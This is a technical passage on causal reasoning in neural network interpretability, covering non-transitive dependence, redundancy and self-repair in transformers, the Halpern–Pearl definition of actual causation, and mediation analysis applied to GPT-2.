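Mueller concludes that we should assume by default that dependence does not carry along a chain, which goes further than Halpern's result. The two simpler conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Halpern points out that when there are several routes, their effects need not cancel. If a chain fails to meet the conditions, we should therefore withhold judgement about whether Y depends on A rather than assume that it doesn't. Mueller argues from the structure of networks and does not measure how often dependence fails to carry over in practice.

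He also advises against assuming anything about two nodes that are not directly connected, unless the nodes between them are a bottleneck "and/or can be determined by" the earlier one. But meeting only one of these conditions is not enough. The boulder determines the ducking, and the detonator press is a bottleneck, yet dependence does not carry along either chain.

The whole residual stream after a layer comes much closer to meeting the conditions. Later layers read nothing else, so if we take the stream at every token position, all routes from earlier components pass through it. Mueller says that chains would be transitive if the middle node were this entire vector. However, a bottleneck alone does not guarantee transitivity. A head in GPT-2 small can change the 768-dimensional stream at a position in only 64 dimensions. If later layers do not use what it writes there, then, as in the dog-bite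 case, the stream depends on the head and the logits depend on the stream, but the logits do not depend on the head.

We can avoid this problem by overwriting the whole stream with the value it takes when A changes. The output must then change exactly as it does when we change A. We can also divide the stream into smaller parts. Hitchcock reports a suggestion by L. A. Paul that the bite affected which hand pressed the button, while the explosion depended on whether the button was pressed, so the two links have different middle terms. Similarly, we can check whether later layers use the directions that a head writes to.

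The larger difficulty is that the whole stream is hard to interpret, so we learn almost nothing about the algorithm from a path that runs from a head to the stream to the logits. Mueller sees no reason to expect bottlenecks at the level of single heads or features, and leaves open how often networks have bottlenecks that people can interpret. A small group of components may come close to being a bottleneck for a particular contrast. The S-inhibition heads may be one example, since restoring them was enough to undo the effect of Zhang and Nanda's name swap. We would expect this if all the relevant information passed through those heads, but it could also happen if another route carried the same information.

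### Does it help that effects are graded?

The boulder either falls or doesn't, but activations and logits vary continuously, so A will normally have at least a small effect on Y. Mueller argues that measuring effect sizes still doesn't solve the problem, because they do not carry along chains either. Suppose B = A, Y = 3B − 2.9A, and A is 1. Setting A to 0 lowers B by 1, and setting B to 0 while keeping A at 1 lowers Y by 3. But setting A to 0 and letting B respond lowers Y by only 0.1. Both links are strong, but the end-to-end effect is a thirtieth of what we would get by multiplying their effects.

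Lewis's later paper *Causation As Influence* replaces all-or-nothing dependence with influence, a pattern in which changing when, how or whether the cause occurs changes the effect. Influence comes in degrees, but Lewis shows that it isn't transitive. C may change D only within a range where D makes no difference to E. For example, let B = 2 + A, with A between 0 and 1, and let Y equal B up to a maximum of 1. Setting B to 0 lowers Y from 1 to 0, but A can only move B between 2 and 3, so A never affects Y.

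Graded measurements do preserve some information. In the first example, a researcher who reports the exact effect of 0.1 will not claim that A is irrelevant. But the number alone does not show that the chain contains two large effects. Mueller adds that researchers often keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold, which turns the graded results back into a list of causes and non-causes. With a threshold of 0.5, B would stay in the graph above and A would disappear.

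### A feature with no inputs

Mueller found a gap of this kind in a published circuit, a subgraph of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. Marks and others had studied how Pythia 70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, continues numbered lists. For example, it predicts "4" after items numbered 1, 2 and 3. Their circuit consisted of learned features, which are activation patterns that a separately trained network picks out and that people can often interpret. One of the circuit's two mechanisms copied earlier elements of the list, and the other promoted the next item in a numerical or other ordered sequence.

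The succession mechanism appeared at a layer 3 attention feature with no incoming connections. The method scored features by their effect on the final prediction, so the circuit did not show how the model detected that it was in the middle of a sequence.

Mueller reran the same method, changing only the target from the logit difference between two possible next tokens to the activation of the succession feature. The new graph contained features and connections missing from the original. In one chain, layer-0 features detected specific numbers, layer-1 features detected sequences of numbers in any order, and layer-2 features detected increasing sequences. Another chain led from features that responded to all commas to features for commas within lists of numbers, and then to features for both the commas and the elements of such lists.

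The result also led Mueller to reinterpret the original feature. He concluded that it does detect succession, but responds mainly to numbers and less to other ordered lists. He labeled the features by hand, based on when each was active and which logits changed most when he ablated it, so the chain is partly his interpretation.

The case shows that scoring features by their effect on the output can leave out steps that explain an important component. It does not show why these steps were left out. The number detectors' effects along different routes may have cancelled each other, as in the boulder case, or they may have been too small to pass the threshold by the time they reached the output.

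### How much to keep in the graph

Keeping every component that affects any other component in the graph would preserve every step, but the graph would soon become too large to read. Even the small Pythia graph included features that respond to numbers inside citations, because many of the texts Mueller used contained citations in that format. These features may reflect those texts more than how the model continues a sequence.

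A graph limited to components that affect the output is shorter, but it may leave out how those components arise. Keeping all local dependences recovers those steps, along with many that hardly matter. Mueller thinks the right balance depends on the purpose. Components that affect the output may be enough for editing a model or removing unneeded parts. To predict how the model will behave on new kinds of input, we need at least some of the local steps, because two models can give the same answers while recognising a sequence in different ways.

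To keep the graph small, he recommends searching over more varied data, so that features tied to one format are less likely to pass the threshold. He also recommends testing the result on separate data that differs from the original in controlled ways, and reading each arrow as a claim about the two nodes it joins, unless the method measured every effect at the output. Read this way, the chain in Pythia shows how the model builds its succession feature from number detectors. To find out whether the prediction of "4" depends on one of those detectors, we still have to ablate it and check the prediction.

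## Causes hidden by redundancy and backups

Ablating a component can leave the output unchanged even if the component helped to produce it. Philosophers call this overdetermination if another component does the same job at the same time, and preemption if a backup takes over only once the original is gone. The usual example of both is a story about two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle.

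### Overdetermination and preemption

In the overdetermined version, both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. Let ST be 1 if Suzy throws, BT be 1 if Billy throws, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. Then BS = ST OR BT. If we remove either throw alone, BS is still 1, so testing the throws one at a time makes it seem that neither broke the bottle.

Partial redundancy can also mislead. Mueller describes two neurons that both excite a third, whose response levels off. Suppose the third neuron's activation is σ(5(a + b) − 2.5), where a and b are the activations of the first two and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With a = b = 1, the third neuron's activation is 0.999. Setting either input to 0 lowers it by only 0.075, but setting both to 0 lowers it by 0.92. A researcher who tests one neuron at a time and ignores effects below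 0.1 would discard both.

In the preemption version, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. To represent this, we need two more variables, SH and BH, for whose rock hits:

SH = ST

BH = BT AND NOT SH

BS = SH OR BH

| Case | Remove Suzy's throw | Remove Billy's throw | Remove both | Does Billy's rock hit when both throw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | Shatters | Shatters | Stays whole | Yes |
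| Preemption | Shatters | Shatters | Stays whole | No |

Ablating the throws gives the same results in both cases. Only the intermediate variable BH tells them apart.

Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the preempting cause and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup compensates only partly. In the example where Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, Billy's aim is perfect, so the bottle would break even without Suzy's throw, and ablation misses her throw as well. Backups in language models usually compensate only partly, so a researcher who ablates one component at a time will underestimate the main component's effect and may overlook the backup.

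Preemption is the easier problem, because we can remove components we already know about and see whether others become important. With overdetermination, we may not know where to start. Mueller recommends also switching components on in runs where they are normally inactive, which works for the same reason that denoising finds the inputs of an OR gate. In 2024 he knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. But he doesn't think researchers can accept a few missed components. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation will miss those kinds more often.

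### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Most people would say that Suzy's rock broke the bottle in the preemption case, although the shattering doesn't depend on her throw. Halpern and Pearl's definition gets this right. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it by letting us hold other variables only at the values they actually had. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

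1. X = x and the outcome both occurred (condition AC1);
2. for some set W of other variables and some alternative values x′, the outcome would not have occurred if we had set X to x′ and held W at its actual values (AC2);
3. no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions (AC3).

If W is empty, AC2 is ordinary counterfactual dependence.

In the preemption case, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so BH was 0. We put BH in W and hold it at 0. If we remove Suzy's throw, nothing hits the bottle and it stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does, and no choice of W changes that. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) works through the same equations and lists two causes, Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit.

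In the overdetermined case, the bottle still breaks if we remove one throw and hold the other at its actual value of 1. It stays intact only if we remove both. The two throws together are therefore the cause, and each is "part of a cause". Earlier versions of the definition made each throw a cause by itself, because they allowed us to imagine that the other child had not thrown. Halpern sees it as an advantage that the new version distinguishes this case from one in which both events were necessary.

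Whether something counts as a cause depends on which variables are in the model. Halpern considers a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started, and adds variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both". Both occurred, so the first two variables are 0. If we hold them at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning counts as a cause in its own right. He regards this as a strength, because anyone who includes such variables presumably cares how the fire started. In a network, dividing a component more finely can therefore turn part of a cause into a cause.

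Holding variables fixed can also create situations that would never arise, like Hitchcock's boulder in mid-air. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we keep the poison and remove the antidote, the man dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of his survival, although he was in danger only because of it. To avoid this result, Halpern disregards counterfactual situations that are less normal than the actual one, but it isn't obvious what "normal" should mean for a network.

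### Why searching sets of components is expensive

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Eight of the heads are backup name movers, and there are about 3.8 trillion possible sets of eight heads. The definition also requires us to choose W, the set of variables held at their actual values. Each variable can belong to the candidate cause, stay at its actual value or respond freely, so n variables allow 3ⁿ combinations. For 144 heads, that is about 5 × 10⁶⁸.

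Halpern proved that deciding whether even a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The list of causes can also be very long. In one of his examples, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. With only two candidates, eight of the winner's supporters would have had to switch sides to change the result, so each of the 24,310 possible groups of eight supporters is a separate cause.

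Exact search is possible for small problems. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) compute bounds on a network's output to rule out many combinations at once. They found every minimal cause in problems with up to 28 variables, or 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations, within three minutes per problem. At 30 variables, they solved about two thirds of the problems in that time. Their variables are yes-or-no facts about the input, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income, not components inside the network.

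Larger problems require approximations. Reyd and colleagues build candidate sets step by step, keeping only those that score as closest to changing the outcome. This can fail for a perfectly redundant pair, since removing either member alone may not bring the outcome any closer to changing. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) sample sets of variables to hold fixed and average the results instead of searching for one set that reveals a dependence. If only a few sets reveal it, sampling can miss them, and in the worst case finding them takes as much computation as trying every set.

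### Self-repair in language models

In self-repair, later components change their output after an ablation and partly restore the behaviour. The first known example was the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues suspected that these backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one part.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They measured each layer's importance by direct logit attribution and by resample ablation on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. Ablating a layer can also disrupt later layers, so they expected it to lower the logit of the model's top answer by at least the layer's direct contribution. For most prompts and layers, the logit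 fell by less.

"The Hydra Effect" gives an example in which ablating attention layer 18 increased the direct contribution of attention layer 20. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was missing. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance shifted with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

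A small example shows why the two need to be distinguished. Suppose an early layer writes x = 1 and a later layer always writes −0.7x, so the output is 0.3. Ablating the early layer lowers the output by 0.3 instead of 1, because the later layer's −0.7 disappears too. A researcher would report this as 70% compensation, even though no backup became active and the later layer still follows the same rule.

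In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in that head's direct contribution to the logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose after the ablation. They concluded that a single clear mechanism was unlikely.

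One contributor was the scale S by which layer normalisation divides the residual stream. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the scale falls to some smaller S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution.

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and removing the head changes the normalisation scale from S to S′, with S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. They traced another share to small groups of MLP neurons that cancel part of what earlier components write, and cancel less when a head is missing. These neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

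It is unclear why models compensate for ablated components, since nobody ablates components in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks a component by accident, which would favour networks that still work without it.

### Conditional co-ablation

If we already know some of the components behind a behaviour, we can remove them and look for others that have become important. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this into a score. Let S be the set of known components and u a candidate. Let z₀ be the logits of the intact model, and let subscripts show what has gone, so that z with subscript S,u means the logits without S and u. Then

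score(u) = E(z_S − z_S,u) − E(z₀ − z_u).

The first term is the size of u's effect after S is removed, and the second is its size in the intact model. To measure size, E takes the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, and averages this variance over prompts. A change that raises all logits equally therefore counts as zero.

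Gong and colleagues prove that a component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model may not be enough to identify it as a backup. Suppose a network outputs p + b + n, where p = 1 is the main component, b = ReLU(1 − p) is its backup and n is always 0. In the intact network, b and n are both 0, so ablating either does nothing, and a small increase in either would raise the output by the same amount. If we ablate p, b rises to 1 and keeps the output at 1. Ablating b then lowers the output to 0, while ablating n still does nothing, so the score is positive for b and zero for n. In general, ablating S changes u's effect by the sum of the interaction terms between u and S, which are the parts of their joint effects that their separate effects don't explain.

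They tested the score on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as S. The logit difference was 2.57 on their prompts, and removing all three name movers lowered it by only 0.28. With them removed, the combined direct contribution of the eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Scoring the other 141 heads took 284 evaluations of the model on the prompts, two for each head and two shared by all of them.

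They then measured how well different scores pick out the eight backups, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best score from the intact model (a gradient method) | 0.665 |
| Best score from the model without the name movers | 0.767 |
| Conditional co-ablation, which compares the two states | 0.941 |
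| Conditional co-ablation with the wrong three heads removed | about 0.40 |

For the last row, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 sets that most resembled the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets did not expose the backups, so the result isn't just a response to damage of a certain size. Normalisation doesn't explain the result either, since the AUC rose to 0.983 when they held the normalisation scale at its clean value.

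The ranking is less accurate at the top than its AUC of 0.941 suggests. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the list, was 0.557, though the best score from the intact model reached only 0.098. A simpler measure, the change in each head's direct contribution to the right name over the wrong one, reached an AUC of 0.971. But it requires knowing the right name, and it closely resembles the method Wang and colleagues first used to identify the backups.

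Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups sustain the behaviour. They removed the name movers and held the eight documented backups at their clean outputs, which reduced the behaviour by a further 0.57. Holding the eight heads they had ranked highest with their own score reduced it by 0.90. Holding random heads reduced it by 0.27, though this figure varied widely between runs.

Freezing the backups is also the experiment AC2 calls for. If we treat the averages as a single run, we can define the outcome as a logit difference above 2. Without the name movers the difference is 2.29, so the outcome does not depend on them. If we also hold the backups at their clean outputs, the difference falls to about 1.7. The three name movers therefore satisfy AC2, so they or some subset of them are an actual cause. This result depends on the threshold, since the same experiment would not make them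 a cause of a logit difference above 1.

Outside this circuit, the evidence is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their score with the amount of repair each head carried in 12 tests, covering four mechanisms. The correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, they used the score to choose induction heads to add to incomplete circuits. These heads worked better than random heads in all eight models, and better than each model's next most induction-like heads in five.

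The method also has to start from a set of known components, so it helps little with overdetermined causes that nobody has found yet. A high score doesn't distinguish a backup from a redundant component that was active all along, because both become more important when the component they can stand in for is removed.

### The counterweight account

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that the ablation releases this opposition rather than recruiting new components. An on-off ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, so they weaken the signal gradually.

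They gave four models of seven to nine billion parameters factual statements to judge as true or false, in pairs that differ only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for a little over half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. They set the core's activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ,

where m is the midpoint of its values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on this one. At a dose of λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = 0 it does not distinguish the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the value from the other statement.

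Suppose the core neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and −1 on the false one, so that m = 1 and Δ = −4. Setting it to zero corresponds to λ = −0.5, so zero ablation removes the signal and also adds half of the opposite one. The value of λ depends on the two activations in each pair. It also varies between pairs under mean ablation, although it is close to neutral on average.

At each dose, they measured how much a later unit, usually a single neuron, contributed to the verdict. To do this, they replaced its activation with its value on the other statement, computed with that statement's core at the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin in favour of the right verdict fell. A negative contribution means that the unit works against the right verdict. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

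contribution = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, with separate values for true and false statements, and γ is the slope. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and a unit with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B has an own value of −0.33 on true statements and a slope of −0.73. It contributes −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the core is neutral, and +0.40 when the core's signal is reversed. When the core is neutral, the neuron still opposes the right verdict, but less than in the intact model.

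Of the 81 units tested downstream of the cores, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at doses of ±0.5 with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with what the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This is some evidence that the coupling exists before any intervention, but the alignment correlated about as strongly with the unit's effect in the intact model.

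The evidence for a straight line is limited. The test doses lie between the fitted ones, and both a quadratic curve and simple interpolation between neighbouring points predicted the responses at those doses more accurately. Beyond λ = −1 the responses level off and the law fails. The fits also use averages over hundreds of pairs, so a unit that switches on at different doses for different prompts could appear to respond gradually. Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their weights promote or suppress words connected with truth and falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other units.

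They repeated the experiment on the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, varying the signal in two of the name mover heads, 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. Two of Wang and colleagues' eight backup heads could not respond because they are in the same layer as the altered heads. Four others had small negative slopes, between −0.02 and −0.13, and the remaining two showed no clear response.

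### Whether the two accounts conflict

The results conflict less than the descriptions of them. Suppose a head has an own value of 0.3 and a slope of −0.3, so that it contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.3 when the signal is gone. Gong and colleagues would call this head a dormant backup, while Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight. A head with a negative slope need not work against the right answer on a clean prompt. As a group, the eight backups in GPT-2 small made a positive direct contribution even before Gong and colleagues removed the name movers.

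The two methods can still select different components. The Gemma neuron's contribution shrinks from −1.06 to −0.33 when the core becomes neutral. Conditional co-ablation is used to find effects that grow in size, so it would probably rank such a neuron low, even though the neuron's weaker opposition helps preserve the verdict.

The link between weights and slopes also doesn't contradict the proof that scores measured on the intact model can miss backups. The proof covers measurements of one candidate at a time, but the alignment compares a candidate's weights with those of the component it compensates for.

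The two accounts differ over how compensation begins. If a backup switches on, its contribution should stay flat as the signal weakens, then rise once the signal falls below some threshold. If it is a counterweight, even a slight weakening should change its contribution in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues' averages are more consistent with a gradual response on the true-or-false task. Gong and colleagues found that removing more of the name movers increased the backups' response, but this fits either account because each removal is a large step. A more direct test would weaken all three name movers in small steps and record each backup's response on individual prompts.

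## Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

When two routes through a network cancel, or a backup compensates for an ablated component, a single measurement of the output combines effects that researchers want to measure separately. Causal mediation analysis, which statisticians developed to study how treatments work, separates the part of an effect that passes through a chosen intermediate variable, the mediator, from the part that doesn't. Researchers who patch activations have borrowed much of their vocabulary from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001).

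### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

In Pearl's example, a drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin. The aspirin may act on the disease itself, or it may strengthen or weaken the drug. With aspirin as the mediator, we can measure four different things:

- The total effect is how much better patients do with the drug than without it, given their usual aspirin habits.
- The controlled direct effect is how much the drug helps if everyone takes the same fixed dose of aspirin, treated or not.
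- The natural direct effect is how much the drug helps if each patient takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
- The natural indirect effect is how much patients improve if we withhold the drug but give each of them the aspirin they would have taken with it.

The two direct effects suit different decisions. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin during treatment needs the controlled direct effect at several aspirin doses. A manufacturer who wants to stop the drug from causing headaches needs the natural direct effect, because patients would still take aspirin for other reasons, in amounts that vary from person to person.

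To write these as formulas, let x* be the reference treatment (no drug) and x the new one. Z(x) is the value the mediator takes under x, and Y(x, z) is the outcome under treatment x with the mediator set to z. Y(x) is short for Y(x, Z(x)), the outcome when the mediator responds normally. For one patient,

total effect = Y(x) − Y(x*)

controlled direct effect at z = Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z)

natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*)

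natural indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*).

For a population, we average over patients.

The list has no controlled indirect effect. We can measure a direct effect by holding the mediator, aspirin, constant, which blocks the indirect route. To measure an indirect effect the same way, we would have to block the direct route, but that route is a single arrow from drug to disease, with no variable along it to hold constant. Holding the drug itself constant would block both routes. A year earlier, Pearl had doubted that indirect effects had any operational meaning. He solved the problem by changing the inputs to each equation. The inputs to the disease equation are "no drug" and the amount of aspirin that goes with "drug".

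Some policies block the direct effect and leave only the indirect one. If the law stops employers from learning an applicant's gender, any effect gender still has on hiring must work through qualifications.

### When the parts do not add up

In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total because neither route's contribution depends on the other. Suppose that each unit of the drug leads a patient to take 2 units of aspirin, and that recovery equals 3 times the drug plus 4 times the aspirin. One unit of the drug then has a direct effect of 3, an indirect effect of 8 and a total effect of 11.

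Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug that works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the model is Z = X and Y = XZ, where X is taking the drug, Z is taking aspirin and Y is recovery, each 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The total effect of the drug on recovery is 1, but the natural direct effect is 0 because the drug does nothing without aspirin, and the natural indirect effect is 0 because aspirin does nothing without the drug.

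The missing part is the interaction between drug and aspirin. In 1992 James Robins and Sander Greenland had given two ways of dividing the total effect that leave nothing out. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, set them out side by side. In the notation above, the first is

total effect = [Y(x) − Y(x, Z(x*))] + [Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*)],

or total indirect effect plus pure direct effect. The second is

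total effect = [Y(x) − Y(x*, Z(x))] + [Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*)],

or total direct effect plus pure indirect effect. The middle terms cancel, so both equations hold for any function Y. The pure effects are the same as Pearl's natural effects. The total indirect effect is what a treated patient would lose by taking only as much aspirin as they would have taken untreated.

The interaction term is the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect. For the patient who needs both, it is 1. The whole recovery counts as an effect of the aspirin route in the first equation and of the direct route in the second, and both equations are correct because they describe different experiments.

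### The boulder again

In the story of the boulder and the hiker, B = A and Y = 1 − A(1 − B). The reference is "no boulder" (A = 0), and the mediator is ducking (B).

| Effect of the boulder | Calculation, with Y(A, B) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 0 |
| Natural (pure) direct | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | −1 |
| Natural (pure) indirect | Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) | 0 |
| Total indirect | Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) | 1 |

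The total effect is 0 because the hiker lives with or without the boulder. The natural direct effect is −1 because the boulder kills a hiker who stays upright, which is the danger that the end-to-end test missed. The natural indirect effect is 0 because ducking changes nothing when no boulder is coming. Ducking still played a part, which appears as an interaction of 1, the difference between the total effect and the sum of the two natural effects (−1).

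The protective route appears only in the total indirect effect, which requires a case where the boulder falls but the hiker behaves as if it hadn't. Hitchcock dismissed this mixed state. The choice between the two indirect effects matters in a network for the same reason. A head that only blocks a harmful signal has no effect when we switch it on in a run without that signal.

Opposing routes also occur in medicine. Pearl cites a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also lowers the risk of thrombosis by preventing pregnancy, which encourages it. The total effect depends on how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant, so he considers the direct effect more useful for applying results from one population to another.

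### Effects along chosen paths

An indirect effect covers every path through the mediator. For an S-inhibition head in GPT-2 small, these include paths that arrive from the duplicate token heads or the induction heads and leave through the name movers or the negative name movers.

Pearl isolates one route by extending the idea of altered inputs to every edge in the graph. Each function in the altered model receives values computed from the new input x along the chosen edges, and values from the reference run on x* along all other edges. The path-specific effect is the change in Y when we run the altered model on x instead of x*.

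His example has a variable X that affects Z and W, while Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y. The aim is to isolate the route X → Z → W → Y. Holding Z or W constant would break the route, since both must vary. To see the construction with numbers, let

Z = 1 + X

W = Z + 2X

Y = Z × W,

and let X change from 0 to 1. In the reference run Z, W and Y are all 1. We then proceed as follows:

1. Z receives the new X, so Z = 2.
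2. W receives the new Z but the old X, so W = 2 + 0 = 2.
3. Y receives the new W but the old Z, so Y = 1 × 2 = 2.

The effect along this route is 2 − 1 = 1. The same procedure works for the other two routes.

| Active route | W | Z as Y receives it | Y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Z → W → Y | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| X → W → Y | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| X → Z → Y | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 4 | 2 | 8 | 7 |

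The three effects add up to 4, but the total effect is 7. The other 3 comes from the multiplication in the last equation, where a change of 1 in Z is multiplied by a change of 3 in W. If Y were Z + W, the three effects would add up to the total effect.

### The recanting witness

In the calculation for X → Z → W → Y, W receives 2 as the value of Z while Y receives 1. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable like Z a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. The input reaches this variable along the chosen route, and at least two paths lead from it to the outcome, one chosen and one blocked. Avin et al. proved that if a graph contains a recanting witness, experiments on its variables cannot determine the path-specific effect. If there is none, experiments can determine it, provided that no unmeasured factor influences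 more than one variable.

In one of their examples, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received the antibiotics they would have been prescribed without AZT. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because survival depends on whether a patient has pneumonia with AZT, while the prescription depends on whether they would have had it without AZT.

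A simplified version of the pair of models in Avin and colleagues' proof shows why trials can't settle this. In it, doctors give antibiotics to exactly those patients who have pneumonia, and patients die only of untreated pneumonia. Each population below has three equally common types of patient.

| Who gets pneumonia? | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A, without AZT | Yes | No | No |
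| Population A, with AZT | No | Yes | Yes |
| Population B, without AZT | No | No | Yes |
| Population B, with AZT | No | Yes | Yes |

In both populations AZT raises the rate of pneumonia from one third to two thirds, so a trial gives the same result in each. But the patients who would die in our scenario, those who have pneumonia only with AZT, make up two thirds of population A and one third of population B. To tell the populations apart, we would have to see the same patient both with and without the drug. Robins and colleagues call quantities that require this "cross-world". For studies on people, they suggest dividing a treatment into components that each act along their own route and that a future trial could give separately.

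A recanting witness causes no problem in a linear model, because the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its edges. Neural networks are nonlinear, but we can run the same pair of prompts through the same network as often as we like. We store the activations from both runs and recompute each component from whichever mixture of inputs the chosen path requires. Path patching works this way. For example, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) describes changing what one MLP layer sends directly to the logits without changing what it sends to the next layer.

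Recanting witnesses occur throughout transformers. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that the residual stream entering a component also bypasses it through the skip connection. When we patch the component, it behaves as if the stream came from one prompt, while later layers also read the stream from the other. We can compute the result exactly, but it may depend on which prompt supplies the rest of the stream.

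### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought mediation analysis to language models to find out which parts of GPT-2 carry gender stereotypes. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

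"Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" measures a neuron's natural direct effect by running a sentence about a man while holding the neuron at its value from the matching sentence about a nurse. To measure the natural indirect effect, it runs the sentence about the nurse and gives the neuron its value from the sentence about the man. The paper repeats this over 2,873 sentences made from 17 templates and 169 professions. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was 112, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training.

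They tested attention heads on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" as the stereotyped continuation and "was screaming" as the other. The intervention changed "she" to "he". The mediators were the heads' attention weights rather than their outputs.

The effects were concentrated in a small share of the heads and neurons. Changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them, and the first six heads that a greedy search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of these neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer. The other components may still have had effects. Many heads and neurons reduced the total, so a small set can match it while leaving out components whose effects offset each other.

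Vig and colleagues also compared separate interventions with joint ones. For heads, the sum of the separate indirect effects came within about 11% of the joint effect. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects added up to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. They concluded that neurons reinforce one another. Some of this gap may arise because the effects are measured on a proportional scale. If 100 neurons each raised the ratio by 5% independently, their separate effects would add up to 5. Together they would multiply the ratio by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, for a joint effect of about 130.

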